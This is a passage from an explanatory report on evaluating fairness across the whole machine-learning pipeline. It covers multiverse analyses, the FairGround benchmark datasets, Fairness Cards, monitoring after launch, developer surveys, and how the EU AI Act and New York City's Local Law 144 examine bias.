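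A developer who picks the fairest of 61,440 pipelines on one test set should test it again on new people, because its score is probably partly due to luck. Simson and colleagues recommend studying how the important choices affect fairness rather than simply picking the pipeline with the best scores.

People outside the development team can help decide which pipelines are reasonable. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a study in which laypeople gave their views on pipeline design. Their choices generally led to fair models that performed well, and were especially effective at preventing developers from dropping groups from the data. The thesis also presents multiversum, a Python package that runs multiverse analyses.

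### Comparing fixes on more than a few datasets

A team choosing a fairness fix might look up which one did best in earlier research. That research relies heavily on a few datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit, all of which have known flaws. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader collection called FairGround, with 44 tabular datasets that each cover between 118 and more than 3.2 million people. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

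FairGround includes software that downloads each dataset and prepares it in a standard way. Users can change the defaults, for example by deleting incomplete records instead of filling in missing values, and can export the data after any step. They can therefore measure the same groups before and after each step, and repeat someone else's experiment exactly.

The researchers combined the datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fixes and a model with no fix on each case, with five random seeds, for 5,440 models in total. No fix was consistently best, and the rankings varied greatly from case to case. Many fixes changed the fairness or performance scores by no more than 0.01.

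The researchers also trained models to predict how well each fix would work from the properties of the dataset. For every fix, one influential property was how easily the other features revealed the protected attribute. The difference in base rates mattered a lot for some fixes and hardly at all for others. A developer can measure both properties before training, but can use them only as a guide to which fixes to try.

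In these experiments, the software reduced each protected attribute to a majority and a minority. Some of the fixes required this simplification, but it could hide gaps, as it could in the insurance study. A fix that did well might have helped one minority group while harming another.

### Testing the served system

Once the model is part of a product, the evaluator should test the whole product. The Qwen audit showed that the evaluator's choices, such as the wording of the prompts, can change the result. Vladimirova and colleagues propose Fairness Cards, which describe the test and make those choices visible. Existing documents such as Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets describe a model or a dataset instead.

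A card would give the wording of the prompts and explain how the tester chose them. It would list the groups and combinations of groups, the settings for generating text, the number of seeds and samples, and the uncertainty in the results. It would name the people or software that scored the answers, define what counted as a refusal, and report each group's refusal rate next to the scores for the answers. It would also say whether the tester tested the finished product or only the underlying model.

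For a card on a chatbot that writes job references, a tester might use five occupations, 20 wordings, ten seeds and four groups, which gives 4,000 references, or 1,000 per group. If about 5% contain a stereotype, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about one percentage point, so the test could miss a gap of less than two points. The real uncertainty is larger, because ten answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Adding wordings would usually provide more information than adding seeds.

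A Fairness Card makes it easier to repeat a test or spot a weak one, but a developer could still try ten sets of prompts and publish a card only for the set with the most flattering results. To prevent this, the developer would need to choose the prompts in advance or report all ten results.

Where people make the final decision, they are part of the served system too. Black and colleagues describe conflicting evidence about the effect these people have. In experiments, paid online workers made less accurate decisions than the algorithm and showed racial bias in how they responded to its predictions. But staff who screened calls about child welfare reduced the disparity between Black and white children. An evaluator can't assume either result, so they should record both the model's recommendation and the person's decision in every case.

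### Monitoring outcomes

After launch, the lender should keep records of applications, recommendations, changes made by staff, final decisions and repayments, all by group. To learn about the people its model refuses, it can approve a small random sample of them. Some will default, so the lender might limit these loans to small amounts.

Black and colleagues list several monitoring tools. One lets programmers write a fairness condition into their code, such as a limit on the gap in approval rates, and warns them when the system violates it. Another compares score distributions between groups and can adjust them automatically. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify tracks common fairness measures while a system runs.

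The lender must decide in advance how large a change should trigger a response. If 100 people from B apply each month and the true approval rate is 35%, an alarm set at a five-point difference from that rate would go off about every third month by chance alone. Combining several months of data reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of a real problem.

### What developers do now

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers use 13 software libraries for measuring or improving fairness. Seven of them, including AI Fairness 360, do both, and the other six only measure it. The researchers found 204 code projects on GitHub that actually used at least one of the libraries.

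| Stage at which projects used a fairness library | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| After labelling the data | 66% |
| After extracting features, before or during training | 63% |
| After evaluating the model | 43% |

Most projects used the libraries at more than one stage. This suggests that many developers already look beyond the model, but it probably overstates how much they test. The researchers identified the stages partly by searching for keywords, and one project they cite as an example of work on the data used only a function for converting files. Many of the projects were exercises for learning about fairness. None of the three categories covers a system in use, so the figures do not measure monitoring.

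Das and colleagues also read 4,212 posts in which developers discussed problems with the libraries. Developers struggled to decide what fairness meant in their own project, and often asked which method to use and how to check that it had worked. A library can calculate many measures quickly, but developers still have to decide which harm matters.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports similar findings from interviews with 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Most concerns about fairness arose early, from unrepresentative data, poor labels or gaps in coverage. Teams often responded by balancing, cleaning or adding to the data, but they did this inconsistently and documented it poorly. They frequently put fairness behind accuracy, deadlines and missing product features. The sample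 is too small to show how common these problems are.

### What the law inspects

Laws could make whole-pipeline evaluation more common, but each tends to focus on one stage. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

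Article 10 does not set a maximum gap in error rates. A provider who read it narrowly might examine the lender's balanced dataset, find nothing wrong, and stop. But the Act separately requires providers to monitor systems after they go on sale, so following Article 10 alone does not meet all of a provider's duties.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products the EU already regulates apply from 2 August 2028.

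The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Commission asked for the standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for measuring bias.

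In the meantime, they can use voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, which describes ways to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression throughout a system's life. Following it does not bring the same legal presumption.

New York City's Local Law 144 focuses on the outputs at the end of the pipeline. It requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group, or gives them a high score, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

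| Rule | Who must act | What it examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Training, validation and test data | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | The tool's selection rates or scores | Enforcement began in July 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Treatment of bias throughout a system's life | Published in 2024 |

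If the lender's model were a hiring tool, the New York audit would reveal the gap that was not visible in the data, because B's selection rate is only 70% of A's. The audit would not show whether the tool was rejecting good candidates, and the law does not set a minimum ratio that the tool must meet. An audit under Local Law 144 and an examination under Article 10 could therefore give opposite impressions of the same tool and both be correct.

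### The cost of testing so much

Testing every combination quickly takes a lot of computing. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 pipelines, and running each with five seeds would mean training 5,120 models. This is feasible for a small model that predicts loan defaults, but not for a large language model.

Testing a sample of combinations may be enough. When Simson and colleagues analysed a random 1% of the pipelines in their insurance study, about 614, the importance scores had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. They could reliably identify the few choices that mattered most from the sample, but they ranked the minor ones much less accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.53. A team could therefore start with a small random sample, then test the important choices thoroughly.

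An organization that builds on someone else's language model can't repeat the pre-training, but it can still vary the fine-tuning data, instructions, filters and prompts, which it controls. Low-compute tests of the data can also catch some errors before training.

Failing to test systematically can also have drawbacks. In 2020 Upstart, a US lending company, agreed to an outside investigation after the NAACP, a civil rights organization, raised concerns about its use of applicants' education. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then built models with different combinations of features to look for a less discriminatory alternative. They found one that was somewhat less accurate, but Upstart had updated its model before they finished. Black and colleagues argue that a search across the whole pipeline might have found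 a better alternative more quickly. This is plausible only if the investigators had some evidence about where to look, because each added stage multiplies the number of possible models.

### When nobody recorded people's groups

Most of these measurements require knowing each person's group. Organizations often lack this information because of privacy law or because they never asked for it. The EU has made it somewhat easier to obtain with the new Article 4a, as printed in *AI Act Documents*. The article allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In EU law, sensitive data include ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age.

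*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the conditions. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be good enough, protect the data it does use and limit their reuse, and delete them after correcting the bias. The article also extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The duty to delete the data may be awkward for an organization that wants to monitor fairness for years, because it will need to measure the same groups again.

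An organization without individual records can sometimes combine its own data with a census. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its applicants' occupations and savings but not their ethnicity. A census shows how ethnicity varies by occupation. The researchers find all the ways of combining the two sources that fit the known totals and calculate the gap for each, which gives a range of possible gaps.

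The range can be very wide. Suppose a bank has 500 applicants in each of two occupations and approves 300 in the first and 200 in the second. According to the census, the first occupation is 80% group A and 20% group B, and the second is 40% A and 60% B. If approval does not depend on group within an occupation, the bank approves 53% of A and 45% of B. But the totals are also consistent with it approving 83% of A and nobody in B, or 33% of A and 75% of B. The bank can't tell from these data which group it favours.

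Ramineni and colleagues tested their method on 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables. The range of possible gaps always contained the true gap. Averaging the possible gaps gave an estimate that was correct on average, but its error had a standard deviation of 0.15, so for any one bank the error could be as large as the gap being measured. A voluntary survey of some applicants might be more informative if enough people answered and they were similar to those who didn't.

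### Developers and deployers

Different organizations often control different stages. A software company may hold the training data and the model, while an employer sets the cut-off and sees who does well in the job. The company can measure errors on its test data, but not on the employer's applicants. The employer can measure selection rates, but often can't retrain the model or find out how the company prepared the data.

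The law divides responsibility in a similar way. Article 10 applies to the provider, and Local Law 144 applies to the employer. Ramineni and colleagues point out that an outside auditor may see only a model's predictions, because privacy rules limit what the data's owner can release. If the auditor finds a gap, the provider can blame the employer's applicants, and the employer can blame the model.

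A contract can reduce this problem. The company could provide counts by group and label at each preparation step, the error rates for each group, and the settings it tested. The employer could report back its selection rates, the changes its staff made, and later the job performance of the people it hired, using the same definitions of groups and outcomes. The contract should also specify who must act if a gap exceeds an agreed limit. A small employer may not have the bargaining power to demand all this from a large supplier, and may hire too few people to measure error rates by itself. Employers using the same tool could combine their results, but they should also report them separately where they have enough data, because a tool that is fair on average may still be unfair at one employer.
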